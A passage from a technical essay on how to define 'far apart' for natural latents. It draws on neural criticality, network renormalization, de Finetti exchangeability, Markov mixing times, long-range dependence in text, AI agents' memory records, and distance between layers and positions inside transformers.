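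Meshulam and Bialek object to explaining signs of criticality by hidden variables. They show that any model in which pairs of neurons interact can be rewritten as one in which neurons respond independently to hidden variables, so they consider the choice between the two kinds of model a false dichotomy. The rewritten model is simpler only if it needs few hidden variables, and they know of no such model that explains all the observed correlations. The obvious candidates are not enough. In the hippocampus, a model that uses only the mouse's position underestimates correlations among groups of three neurons. In the retina, neurons remain correlated when researchers compare the same moment in repeated showings of a film, so what the animal sees can't be the only hidden variable.

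These are good reasons to doubt that Morrell and colleagues have found the true mechanism in the brain. But the mathematical equivalence still limits what we can learn from correlation distance, because an interacting network and a set of independent neurons with hidden inputs can have exactly the same correlations, and therefore the same distances. To learn whether a neuron's neighbours depend on it, we would need to intervene, for instance by silencing it and watching the others.

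Another result is a reason for caution when fitted models are used as evidence for criticality. *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons* (Carcamo and Lynn, 2026) fitted a simple magnet model to 146 recordings from mice, using only the average activity and the total strength of correlations. The recordings differed greatly, but the fitted models all moved towards a critical line as the number of neurons grew. The paper also shows mathematically that a wide range of measurements leads to this line when the population is large, so being close to it doesn't show that the brain has tuned itself to be there. The real correlations still matter, since models fitted to shuffled activity were not critical.

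Their result concerns fitted models and doesn't explain the scaling that appears when researchers merge neurons. It is unclear whether that scaling appears only near a critical point, according to *Phenomenological renormalization group in neuronal models near criticality* (2025). Researchers still use the procedure, for example in *Hierarchical organization of critical brain dynamics* (2026).

### Calculating correlations from links

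If we know the links of a network, we can calculate which nodes should behave alike without measuring their behaviour. *Spectral-Space RG Theory Based on Universal Scaling Relations* (Kim and Kahng, 2025) applies this idea in a new version of diffusion-based renormalization. Kim and Kahng use "dynamical correlations" to mean that two nodes play similar parts in the slow patterns of diffusion.

Like Wilson's version, their method keeps only the slowly fading patterns. It uses them to score every pair of nodes, including each node paired with itself. It then joins each node to the one with which it has the highest positive score. A node whose highest positive score is with itself becomes the centre of a block. Finally, the method links the blocks that have the strongest scores between them and keeps the largest connected piece.

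Suppose we keep the two slowest patterns in the network of eight people. Ana scores 0.50 with herself, 0.29 with each of her three friends and 0.07 with Ben, so she becomes the centre of a block. Each friend scores 0.29 with Ana but only 0.17 with themselves, so they join her block. Ben's side works the same way, which gives the two expected blocks.

For the European power grid, the method creates a direct link between Denmark and Spain that the original network doesn't have. Kim and Kahng compare this with an earlier finding that electrical faults in Greece can affect the grid's frequency in Spain through northern countries, including Denmark. This is encouraging, but we can't infer from one similar case how many of the method's other new links correspond to real effects. Kim and Kahng also warn that turning the scores into links that are either present or absent can create false links.

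Two short steps of diffusion may not give the same network as one long step. In one of Kim and Kahng's examples, an early step disconnects some nodes, so later steps can't produce a network that the method gives directly from the original. They therefore recommend starting from the original network each time.

This approach avoids the circle because the distances come from the links. We can therefore test whether measured activity is more similar at short distances, and the result could go either way. For the power grid, we could compare the scores with recorded frequencies in every pair of regions. But the method needs a known network, so it can't provide distances for stock returns or for recordings of neurons whose connections are unknown.

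## Can exchangeable samples replace distance?

If someone flips a coin 2,000 times, we can list the results in any order without losing anything useful. Random variables are *exchangeable* if their joint probability doesn't change when we reorder them. Every pair of flips then has the same mutual information, so a distance based on dependence would put all pairs equally far apart.

The coin's bias is still a good summary of the flips. In a gas, we look for what distant regions have in common, but with exchangeable samples we can look for what all of them share, and it doesn't matter which ones we compare.

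### De Finetti's theorem

In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved that every exchangeable sequence of bits behaves like flips of a coin with an unknown bias, provided that the sequence could go on forever. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, state the theorem as

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^n p^{x_i}(1-p)^{1-x_i}\, d\mu(p).$$

This means we would get the same probabilities by drawing a number $p$ from some distribution $\mu$ and then making each bit 1 with probability $p$, independently of the others. Only one $\mu$ fits any given sequence. If $\mu$ is uniform, for example, the first bit has a 1/2 chance of being 1. The first two bits are both 1 with probability $\int_0^1 p^2\,dp = 1/3$, so if the first bit is 1, the chance that the second is also 1 rises to 2/3. The bits depend on each other only because they share $p$.

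The latent here is $p$. *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures* (Orbanz and Roy, 2013) explains that the fraction of ones in the sequence converges to $p$, so $p$ is the long-run frequency of ones. The theorem also holds for other kinds of data. For rolls of a die, the latent is the set of six long-run frequencies.

Ye and Namkoong (2024) emphasise in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* that uncertainty about the latent is then uncertainty about data we haven't seen yet. Two people who make the same predictions about every possible run of flips therefore have the same beliefs about $p$, whatever other latents they use.

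### Two batches of coin flips

The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because any two batches of flips are independent once we know $p$. Redundancy improves with batch size, as it did with more people per block in the survey. If the probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, guessing it from the majority in a batch of 25 flips gives the wrong value 1.7% of the time, compared with about 0.001% for a batch of 101. The bias therefore approaches an exact natural latent as the batches grow.

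Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the coin's bias is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Someone who sees only the second batch needs 0.058 more bits on average to describe the first median. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, for which the two medians can easily differ.

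The median is thus redundant with an error of 0.058 bits. Because the bias mediates exactly, it must determine the median to within twice that, or about 0.12 bits. This error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so with 100,000 flips per batch it would be about 0.01 bits.

However, the median isn't a natural latent, because it leaves out most of what the batches have in common. Two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits, and the median accounts for less than one of them. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth keeps more of the shared information, but a single batch then leaves about a third of a bit of uncertainty about the rounded value, since a bias near 0.45 could round either way. Larger batches reduce this uncertainty, but they share finer detail that the rounding discards. When the bias can be any number, there is always a last digit that one batch can't determine, although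 that digit becomes a smaller part of the shared information as the batches grow.

Exchangeability makes it much easier to choose a partition for the coin flips. Using the first and last thousand flips gives the same result as using the odd and even ones, because any two batches of 1,000 have the same joint distribution. We still have to choose the number and size of the batches. A few large batches work better than many small ones, partly because the error bound that Wentworth and Lorell prove grows with the number of batches.

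### When the samples run out

De Finetti's theorem can fail for a finite sequence. Suppose we draw both balls, without replacement, from an urn containing one red and one black ball. The draws are exchangeable because red then black is as likely as black then red. If they were independent given some probability $p$ of red, the probability of two reds would be the average of $p^2$, and the probability of two blacks the average of $(1-p)^2$. Both probabilities are zero for this urn, so $p$ would have to be always 0 and also always 1, which is impossible. A shared $p$ can only make the draws more alike, but drawing without replacement forces these two to differ.

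The problem becomes small as the number of samples grows. If we know how often each value occurs among $n$ exchangeable samples, the first $k$ are like balls drawn without replacement from an urn of $n$ balls. If we put each ball back, the draws would be independent given the contents of the urn. The two procedures give different results only if we draw the same ball twice, which is unlikely when $k$ is much smaller than $n$.

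Persi Diaconis and David Freedman turned this argument into a bound in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). If each sample can take $c$ values, the variation distance between the first $k$ samples and the closest mixture of independent draws is at most

$$\frac{2ck}{n}.$$

Variation distance here is twice the largest difference between the two descriptions' probabilities for the same event. For $k = 10$ draws from an urn with $n = 1{,}000$ balls of two colours, the bound is 0.04, so the two probabilities of any event differ by at most two percentage points. If the number of possible values is unlimited, the bound is $k(k-1)/n$.

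We can use the original theorem with finitely many observations. Orbanz and Roy point out that exchangeability is an assumption about the source of the data. It is enough that the source could keep producing samples and that their order would never matter.

### Why social networks don't fit

We can also apply the idea to networks. A random network is exchangeable if the probability of a pattern of links stays the same when we relabel the nodes. According to the *Aldous–Hoover theorem*, we can generate any infinite exchangeable network by giving each node an independent random number $U_i$ between 0 and 1 and then linking nodes $i$ and $j$ with probability

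$$W(U_i, U_j).$$

The function $W$, which may itself be random, corresponds to the coin's bias. In a stochastic block model of friendships, for example, $U_i$ determines person $i$'s group, and $W$ gives the probability that two people are friends based on their groups. If we choose two separate sets of people without looking at their friendships, the friendships within one set are independent of those within the other given $W$. If both sets are large enough to estimate $W$ well, $W$ is a candidate for a natural latent. It describes what fraction of people belong to each group and how likely friendships are within and between groups, but not which group each person belongs to.

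The theorem rules out realistic social networks. The expected fraction of pairs with a link is the average value of $W$, which doesn't depend on the number of nodes. If people in a town of 10,000 have 100 friends each on average, about 1% of pairs are friends. With the same $W$, each of Facebook's 1.59 billion users in 2016 would have about 16 million friends on average. An exchangeable network must therefore be either *dense*, with the number of links growing as the square of the number of nodes, or empty.

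Sparsity also makes random batches almost useless. If 1.59 billion people have 100 friends each, a random set of 1,000 people will contain about 0.03 friendships on average. Most sets will contain none, so we can't learn anything from them about how friendships form.

Dividing every link probability by the number of nodes makes the network sparse. But Orbanz and Roy object that this is the same as generating a dense network and deleting links at random, so it can't reproduce typical features of real networks, such as a power law in the number of links per node.

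Caron and Fox (2014), in *Sparse graphs using exchangeable random measures*, solve this by changing what we reorder. They place the nodes along an endless line, and give each a positive "sociability" $w_i$. Two different nodes have a link with probability

$$1 - e^{-2w_iw_j},$$

which has the same form as the multiscale renormalization model. If we cut the line into equal intervals and shuffle them, the probabilities stay the same. A longer stretch of line gives a larger network. When every stretch contains infinitely many nodes with very low sociability, most of them have no links and never appear in the data, and the number of links grows more slowly than the square of the number of nodes that do appear.

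This gives realistic sparse networks, but the nodes are no longer exchangeable in the original sense. If we list people in the order they get their first link, the table of who is linked to whom depends on that order. *Edge-exchangeable graphs and sparsity* (2016) describes an approach that instead treats the links as the samples and assumes that their order of arrival doesn't matter.

### Documents, but not words in order

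News articles from a short period are often close to exchangeable. The words within an article are not, because successive words depend on each other and changing their order can change the meaning, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, argue that exchangeability is still a reasonable starting assumption for an article's topics. Shuffling the words of a report on a football match destroys its grammar, but we can still tell that it is about football. They used a standard topic model, which ignores word order, to test whether language models represent topics. The language models' internal representations encoded both the topics that had generated artificial documents and those that the topic model found in real text.

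The latent variable depends on whether we treat words or articles as the samples. If the samples are the words of one article, the latent is that article's mixture of topics. If they are whole articles, the latent describes the collection, including which topics it covers and how common each one is.

### Do language models ignore an irrelevant order?

A language model reads even exchangeable data in some order. If it learned from a list of coin flips as de Finetti's theorem describes, its forecasts for the next flip and for a flip much later in the list would be the same, because nothing distinguishes the two flips. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*:

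$$P(X_{n+1}=x \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = P(X_{n+k}=x \mid x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* with several models, including GPT-3, Llama 2 and GPT-4. They gave each model 50 flips of a biased coin, had it continue the list many times, and compared the continuations with those of an ideal statistical model. Continuations of 25 flips mostly passed, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three biases. Continuations of 100 flips failed more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test.

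Some failure over long runs is unsurprising. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short runs, and the failures with bell-curve data occurred in runs of only 50 numbers.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are sensitive to order but ask how much this harms their predictions. They tested two Qwen2.5 models on real coin-flip data, first mixing 1% uniform guessing into the predictions to avoid extreme probabilities. After 256 symbols, the models' log loss was 0.020 and 0.011 bits per flip higher than that of ideal predictions. For a fair coin, that is like giving heads a probability of 58% or 56% instead of 50%. They also prove that averaging a model's predictions over several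 orders gives a log loss no higher, on average, than using a single order.

These results are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues. Chlon and colleagues gave the models real flips at every step, whereas Falck and colleagues let them continue from their own output, so that early errors could influence later ones.

Drift can also stop after a while. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. The model's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five answers from separate runs removed most of the shift. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it.

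For anyone looking for a latent in a model's predictions, it is therefore worth checking that shuffling the samples gives about the same result.

### Someone still has to choose the samples

Shuffling any dataset makes it exchangeable, but this can hide the structure we are looking for. If we shuffle the line of bits in which neighbours usually agree, we can still find the proportion of ones but no longer see that neighbours agreed. Exchangeability is a good reason to ignore order only if the original order contained no useful information.

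We also have to know which samples share a source. Suppose one coin lands heads 30% of the time and another 70%, and we mix equal numbers of unlabelled flips from both. The overall frequency of heads is 50%, which describes neither coin. In the survey of nurses and teachers, the records of the 25 nurses in Lyon are exchangeable with each other, but swapping a Lyon nurse's record with a Nantes teacher's changes the joint probability. Treating all 100 records as exchangeable would ignore both the cities and the professions.

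Wentworth gives the example of trees of the same species, which have roughly the same DNA sequence even when they grow far apart. Most of the sequence has no visible effect, and biologists had the concept of it long before they could read it. It still counts as information that is relevant far away, because the trees all inherited it from common ancestors. The trees are like batches of flips from one coin, except that you can learn nearly the whole sequence from a single tree.

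Wentworth notes that the copies of the genome in different cells of one tree can also count as far apart. But the latent then includes whatever is peculiar to that tree, while comparing different trees leaves only what the species has in common, and comparing oaks with pines leaves still less. Trees of one species aren't perfectly exchangeable, because neighbours in a forest are often close relatives and share more than the typical sequence of their species. We could avoid this by choosing trees from different forests, but then we would be using distance again.

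## Does time provide a distance in text, processes and agents' records?

Texts, weather records and logs of an AI agent's actions have a useful order, which exchangeable samples lack, so we can use the number of steps between two entries as a distance. Time is the most natural substitute for space because the data arrive in order and causes come before effects. In a Markov chain, each moment is a Markov blanket between the past and the future, so a long record contains many blankets, unlike an expander graph.

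However, moments far apart in time aren't always nearly independent. If a light alternates between on and off every second, its state now determines its state a million seconds later. We therefore also need to know how quickly the dependence between a process's states weakens as the time between them grows.

### Mixing time and relaxation time

The *mixing time* of a Markov chain is how long it takes to nearly forget where it started. *Total variation distance* makes "nearly" precise. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If $\mu$ contains the long-run probabilities of the states, the mixing time is

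$$t_{\text{mix}} = \min\left\{t : \max_s \left\| P(X_t \mid X_0 = s) - \mu \right\|_{\text{TV}} \le \tfrac{1}{4}\right\}.$$

We choose the starting state $s$ whose influence lasts longest and wait until every event's probability is within 25 percentage points of its long-run value. The threshold of 1/4 is a convention. *Mixing times of Markov Chains*, a set of Cambridge lecture notes, introduces the subject with the question of how many times we need to shuffle a deck of cards.

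The *relaxation time* depends on the second-largest eigenvalue $\lambda_2$ (by absolute value), which also sets how fast mutual information fades:

$$t_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{1-|\lambda_2|}.$$

For the line of bits, $\lambda_2$ is 0.9, so the relaxation time is 10 steps. The mixing time is 7 steps.

The two measures can differ much more in larger systems. A thousand independent copies of that line still have a relaxation time of 10 steps, but their joint mixing time is about 37 steps. After 20 steps each bit is only slightly biased towards its starting value, but the bias is easy to detect across a thousand bits.

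The time a process takes to become independent of its starting state also differs from the time it takes to reach a particular state. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) gives the example of a walker that jumps to a random one of $L$ nodes at every step. Its position is independent of its starting node after one step, but it needs $L$ steps on average to reach a given node. The blinking light reaches both states within two seconds but never mixes, because its starting state determines every later one.

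### A process with two time scales

Suppose the state of a process consists of two independent bits. The fast bit flips with probability 0.4 per step, so its correlation with its own value $n$ steps earlier is $(1-2\times0.4)^n = 0.2^n$. The slow bit flips with probability 0.001 per step, which gives a correlation of $0.998^n$.

| Steps apart | Correlation of the fast bit | Correlation of the slow bit | Shared information (bits) |
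|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.998 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 50 | about 0 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 500 | about 0 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | about 0 | 0.00004 | about 0 |

The number of steps between the two moments is called the *lag*. If "far away" means a lag of 50 steps, the slow bit is the only information worth keeping, but at a lag of 5,000 steps nothing is worth keeping, because the process has a mixing time of 347 steps and a relaxation time of 500.

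A longer lag can make a natural latent worse. Let the two blocks be the complete state at two moments, and let the latent be the slow bit at the earlier one. At a lag of 5, the blocks share almost no information beyond the latent, and someone who sees only the later block needs 0.045 more bits to describe it. At a lag of 50, they need 0.28 bits, because the slow bit has had more time to flip. The best lag is long enough for the fast bit to lose its correlation with its earlier value, but much shorter than the slow bit's relaxation time.

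Whether a natural latent exists also depends on the number of blocks. If we use 100 snapshots taken 50 steps apart, neighbours share 0.72 bits, but the first and last share practically nothing. The whole series therefore has no natural latent, as with the individual records in the survey, although two nearby snapshots have an approximate one.

The slow bit stands out because of the gap between the two time scales, and any lag from about 5 to 50 steps gives the same summary. Suppose instead that the process has ten bits, with relaxation times of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 steps. Each time we double the lag, roughly one more bit drops out of the summary, and no lag is a better choice than its neighbours.

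### Slow variables in molecular simulation

Chemists face this choice when they simulate proteins. The fastest chemical bonds vibrate in about ten femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁴ seconds), while the fastest-folding proteins take around a microsecond to fold, a hundred million times as long. For studying folding, the useful summary is a *slow variable*, such as whether the protein is folded, rather than the exact positions of its atoms.

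A common way to find slow variables is to sort the simulated shapes into groups and count how often the molecule moves from one group to another over a lag of $\tau$ steps. These counts give a Markov chain. Researchers convert each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of its transition matrix into a time scale, $-\tau/\ln\lambda$, and look for a large gap between the slow and fast time scales. There may not be a clear gap, because proteins have many movements at intermediate speeds.

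If the groups capture the slow variable well, the calculated time scale should be the same at every lag. For the slow bit, lags of 1 and 50 steps both give about 500 steps. But if we misread the slow bit 20% of the time, the correlation between readings $n$ steps apart falls to $0.36 \times 0.998^n$. The calculated time scale is then about 1 step at a lag of 1, 45 at a lag of 50 and 331 at a lag of 1,000. Researchers therefore increase the lag until the time scales stop changing. If they keep changing, the groups probably mix shapes that the molecule rarely moves between.

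### Why text has no obvious "far enough"

In a finite Markov chain that mixes, the information one state gives about a later one eventually decays exponentially with the time between them. Lin and Tegmark prove that this is still true if we see only a noisy output of the chain and not its state. The roughly power-law decay they measured in text therefore can't come from such a process. A chain could in principle match the measurements over a limited range if its state included enough earlier symbols, but remembering 1,000 symbols from a four-letter alphabet would take more than 10⁶⁰² parameters.

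They suggest that the slow decay comes from nested structure, as when a book contains chapters, paragraphs and sentences. In a simple model, a writer starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces every symbol with two new ones that depend on it. Suppose each new symbol has a correlation of 0.9 with the one it replaced. Two symbols 1,000 places apart typically have their nearest common ancestor about ten rounds back, so 20 links join them and their correlation is $0.9^{20}$, or 0.12. Along the line of bits, the correlation after 1,000 steps is about 10⁻⁴⁶. In the writer model, correlation falls exponentially with distance in the tree of replacements, but only as a power of distance in the text.

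Some of the measured long-range dependence has little to do with meaning. Lin and Tegmark note that much of it seems to come from poems in their French sample and from web-page formatting in their Wikipedia sample.

Comparing single symbols can also be misleading. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that repeats one randomly chosen word forever. Any two words in it share as much information as a word can contain, however far apart they are, but two long passages share no more than two single words do. The paper also constructs two artificial processes in which the dependence between single variables falls at the same rate with distance, although the information shared by long passages grows much faster with their length in one than in the other.

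They therefore measured how much information the two halves of a passage share. They used Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, to estimate how much easier the second half is to predict given the first. In Wikipedia articles and books published before 1919, the shared information grew as $L^\beta$, a power of the passage's length $L$, over thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments the model reads).

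The exponent that describes how shared information grows with passage length is uncertain. An early study of text up to 100 characters long found about 0.5, which means that a passage 100 times longer has about 10 times as much shared information. A later study that compressed millions of tokens found about 0.95, which raises the increase to about 79 times, but Chen and colleagues consider that exponent too high. They expect their own method, which depends on how well the model predicts English, to underestimate the exponent.

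This growth matters for abstraction because a latent that makes the two halves independent must contain at least as many bits as the halves share. A single state is enough for a finite Markov chain of any length, but no summary of fixed size is enough for text passages of every length. The halves are adjacent, so the measurement doesn't directly show what information they would still share if there were a gap between them. But the shared information couldn't keep growing if words far from the boundary contributed nothing.

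The same limit applies to a language model's memory. A *transformer*, the usual design for language models, stores information about every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A *state-space model* compresses the text it has read into a memory of fixed size. Chen and colleagues trained both kinds on 4,096-token passages from books. A transformer with 355 million parameters predicted early tokens worse than a state-space model with 790 million, but it caught up at later positions.

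Slow decay also makes it hard to decide when two passages are far enough apart. For the Markov process that Lin and Tegmark plot for comparison, mutual information falls as $e^{-d/6}$, so every 28 symbols of added distance remove 99% of what remains. If it falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$, as in the critical magnet they also plot, removing 99% requires a distance 10,000 times as large. A gap of 10 symbols would have to grow to 100,000, about the length of a short novella.

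A particular text may still have useful boundaries. Passages from different chapters of a book share its subject and style, while passages from different authors may share little beyond their language. One can check any chosen gap by doubling it and seeing whether the summary changes.

### Notes let information skip ahead

AI agents built on language models can work for so long that the text they accumulate no longer fits in their *context window*, the limited amount of text they can read at once. *Organize then Retrieve* (2026) points out that cutting off older text loses long-range dependencies, so agents have to store and retrieve what they need. Agents increasingly do this across separate sessions as well as within one, according to Omri, Gan and colleagues in *Agent Memory* (2026).

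Suppose an agent saves the fast bit in a file at step 0, works on something else, and reads the file at step 5,000. The agent's action at step 5,000 can depend completely on the fast bit's value at step 0, even though the action contains no information about the bit's value at step 4,900. In this record, dependence doesn't fall with the number of steps between two events.

When the record contains only what the agent saw and did, information seems to jump from the step that writes a file to a much later step that reads it, as with the old photograph of a star. The file existed at every step in between, so including it in the state makes each moment a Markov blanket again. We could instead add a link from the step that writes a file to each step that reads it, and measure distance in hops along the resulting graph, so that those steps are near each other, as they should be.

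An agent can leave information in its surroundings without meaning to. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) study observations that reveal something about the past, such as a folded page that shows where a reader stopped. They prove that when a history contains such an observation, we can remove at least one other observation from it without losing any information about what comes next.

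Martin and colleagues then trained simple agents to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path marked on the ground earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no visible path. This result alone is weak evidence of memory, because a marked route to the goal would help even an agent with no past to remember. A further experiment, in which the path appeared as the agent moved, is more relevant, and they report that agents used the environment as memory there too.

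### The agent's behaviour changes the distance

An agent's actions affect what happens next, whereas nobody chooses how often the bits flip in the two-bit process. Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) stress in *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* that mixing time depends on both the environment and the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions.

For example, the slow bit could represent which of two rooms an agent is in, and the fast bit its position within the room. If the agent changes rooms once every 1,000 steps on average, the correlation between its rooms at times 50 steps apart is 0.90. For a second agent that changes rooms ten times as often, the correlation is only 0.36. The room is therefore a much better long-range summary of the first agent's record than of the second's, even though the building is the same.

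Riemer and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of environments that get larger while keeping distinct regions, the mixing time grows at least as fast as a power of the number of states. Agents move between regions slowly, so for a long time an agent's likely location depends on the region it started in.

Riemer and colleagues measured mixing time, the number of steps it takes for an agent's average reward to come within a chosen error of its long-run value and stay there. They combined up to seven Atari games into one environment that switched between games at random, with trained agents staying in each game for a fixed number of steps at a time. The mixing time grew roughly in proportion to both the number of games and the length of each stay. For a common setup of six games with stays of 50 million steps, they extrapolated a mixing time of about 5 billion steps for a 10% error and 15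 billion for a 5% error.

These figures are extrapolations and concern only reward. Other information about the start could disappear sooner or last longer. Still, the figures suggest that even a record of 100 million steps could cover only two games and represent the whole poorly.

Later work examines what makes mixing faster or slower. Riemer, Khetarpal and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Context Length and Mixing Times for Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, show that letting a policy depend on more of the past can make its performance slower to evaluate. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (2026) keeps an agent's policy close to one already known to mix well. This helped learning and exploration, especially where bottlenecks between regions were severe.

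### When one record is not enough

If a process mixes, we can turn one long record into many nearly independent samples. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes keeping only about one observation per mixing time. For the two-bit process, a lag of 5,000 steps, which was useless for finding the slow bit, is a cautious choice and leaves 200 samples from a million steps.

This requires some idea of the mixing time, which *MINT* (2026) notes can be hard to estimate directly from recorded sequences. In a record of 500 steps, there is a 61% chance that the slow bit never flips. The bit would then look constant, and the process would seem to mix after a single step.

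Some agents' records never mix. An agent may delete a file it can't recover or send an email it can't take back, and the effects can last for the rest of the record. Ordinary note-taking can also prevent mixing. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) describes agents that read from their memory, act, and add an entry at every step. If they never delete anything, their memory is never in the same state twice, so the full process has no long-run distribution. Some parts of their behaviour, such as their success rate, may still stabilise.

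Many separate runs of the agent from the same starting point are then a better source of far-apart blocks. The runs are exchangeable if nothing carries over between them, and what they have in common reflects the agent and its environment, not the accidents of one history. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes memory used within a task from memory that persists across tasks. If the agent has persistent memory, we have to reset that memory before each run, or later runs will depend on earlier ones.

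## What is near and what is far inside a transformer?

Entries in an agent's log are ordered only by time, while each activation in the language model behind the agent has both a token position and a layer. We could measure the distance between two activations by token position, by layer, or by how much changing one changes the other.

### How a transformer passes information along

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers called the token's embedding. This is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Each layer makes two additions. *Attention* scores the current position and all earlier ones for relevance, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and brings in a weighted sum of information from those positions. A small network called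 an *MLP* then processes each position separately. If $h_{l,t}$ is the stream at position $t$ after layer $l$, then

$$h_{l,t} = h_{l-1,t} + a_{l,t} + m_{l,t},$$

where $a_{l,t}$ comes from attention and $m_{l,t}$ from the MLP. Writing out all the updates gives

$$h_{l,t} = h_{0,t} + \sum_{i=1}^{l} (a_{i,t} + m_{i,t}).$$

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at each position into probabilities for the next token.

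Layer 80's input is a sum that includes layer 1's output, so the layers in between don't have to pass it on. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this property identity mapping. Attention provides a similar shortcut between positions, since a layer can read any earlier position in one step.

Information can't flow to an earlier position, and it can get from a late layer to an early one only when the model produces a token and then takes it as input. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits.

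### Three tokens and four layers

Suppose a model with four layers reads three tokens. If what each layer adds at each position counts as one node, there are 12 nodes. How many steps separate the layer 1 node at the first token from the layer 4 node at the last?

If each layer passed on only its own output, information would take three steps to get from layer 1 at the first token to layer 4 at the third token, going through layers 2 and 3. There are six such paths, because the information can change position at different layers. With the residual stream, it can get there in one step, because layer 4 uses attention to read the stream at the first token, which still includes what layer 1 added. The six three-step paths remain, along with six two-step paths.

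In this model, 36 ordered pairs of nodes go from an earlier layer to a later one without going back to an earlier token.

| Steps apart | Pairs without the residual stream | Pairs with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 36 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |

The last column would look the same for 80 layers and 100,000 tokens, as long as every layer can attend to all earlier text. Hop distance then shows only whether one activation can influence another, so it is even less useful here than in a small-world network.

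A single-step connection can still be weak, because later layers receive the sum of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs, not the separate terms. If the embedding and the outputs of 80 layers were 81 vectors of equal length in unrelated directions, their sum would be about nine times as long as each vector, and each would account for about 1% of its squared length. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that features from much earlier layers are still present in the sum, but the network can no longer access them individually.

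### Distance by layer

The simplest alternative is to count the layers between two activations. Early experiments gave this measure some support. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) reported that swapping two adjacent layers of BERT, an early 12-layer transformer, reduced performance on a language task by only 2% on average, while swapping layers farther apart generally did more damage. But in *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), replacing a run of middle layers with copies of the center layer did far more damage than any other change tested, and quickly reduced performance to chance.

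*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) shows why swapping two layers can give a different result from replacing one with a copy of the other. Suppose one layer adds 2 to a running total and the next adds 3. Swapping them still gives 5, but replacing the second with a copy of the first gives 4. The two layers are therefore at distance zero if distance is measured by the effect of swapping, but not if it is measured by the effect of replacement. In all the trained models Garcia tested, swapping two layers changed the predictions no more than replacing one with the other.

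Another option is to call two layers near if their activations are similar. Garcia used this measure and, separately, the swapping test to choose which layers to remove from the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. Removing layer 7, chosen by similarity, raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.6%, while removing layer 17, chosen by the swapping test, raised it by 2.5%. With three layers removed, the increases were 24.3% for similarity and 10.2% for the swapping test.

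Neighbouring layers have highly similar streams partly because each layer only adds a vector to the stream. If the stream has length 9 and the next layer adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the cosine similarity between the old and new streams is 0.994, however important the addition is. *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) finds that the accumulated states are highly redundant across layers, while the changes each layer makes are much more diverse. So two layers can be near or far depending on whether we compare the streams or the additions.

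The distance between neighbouring layers also varies. In GPT-2-Medium, an older 24-layer model, Garcia measured how far the predicted probabilities shift when one layer replaces another. The shift was below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs, but 2.60 for the remaining pair, the first two layers.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Layers in the first half strongly affected later ones. Layers in the second half affected each other much less, although they still mattered for the model's predictions. Some pairs of layers directly affected each other even though they were not close in depth. Most of these measurements used only ten maths problems, but the main results also appeared in other Llama and Qwen models.

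The same researchers trained linear maps to predict the activations of a deeper Qwen model from those of a shallower one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 10 of 20 would correspond to layer 20 of 40. Distances counted in layers are therefore not comparable between models of different depths.

The pattern is not universal. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports similar tests on models trained on protein sequences. Skipping early layers usually had the larger effect on later computation, but in one model, ESM3, skipping layers in the first half tended to have little effect.

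### Distance by token position

Distance between positions in the text seems more natural, and many transformers use it explicitly. Rotary position encodings, for example, rotate each vector that attention compares through an angle that depends on its token's position, so the attention score depends on how far apart the two tokens are. But transformers can also work without position encodings. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3, a large open-weight model released in July 2026, has none.

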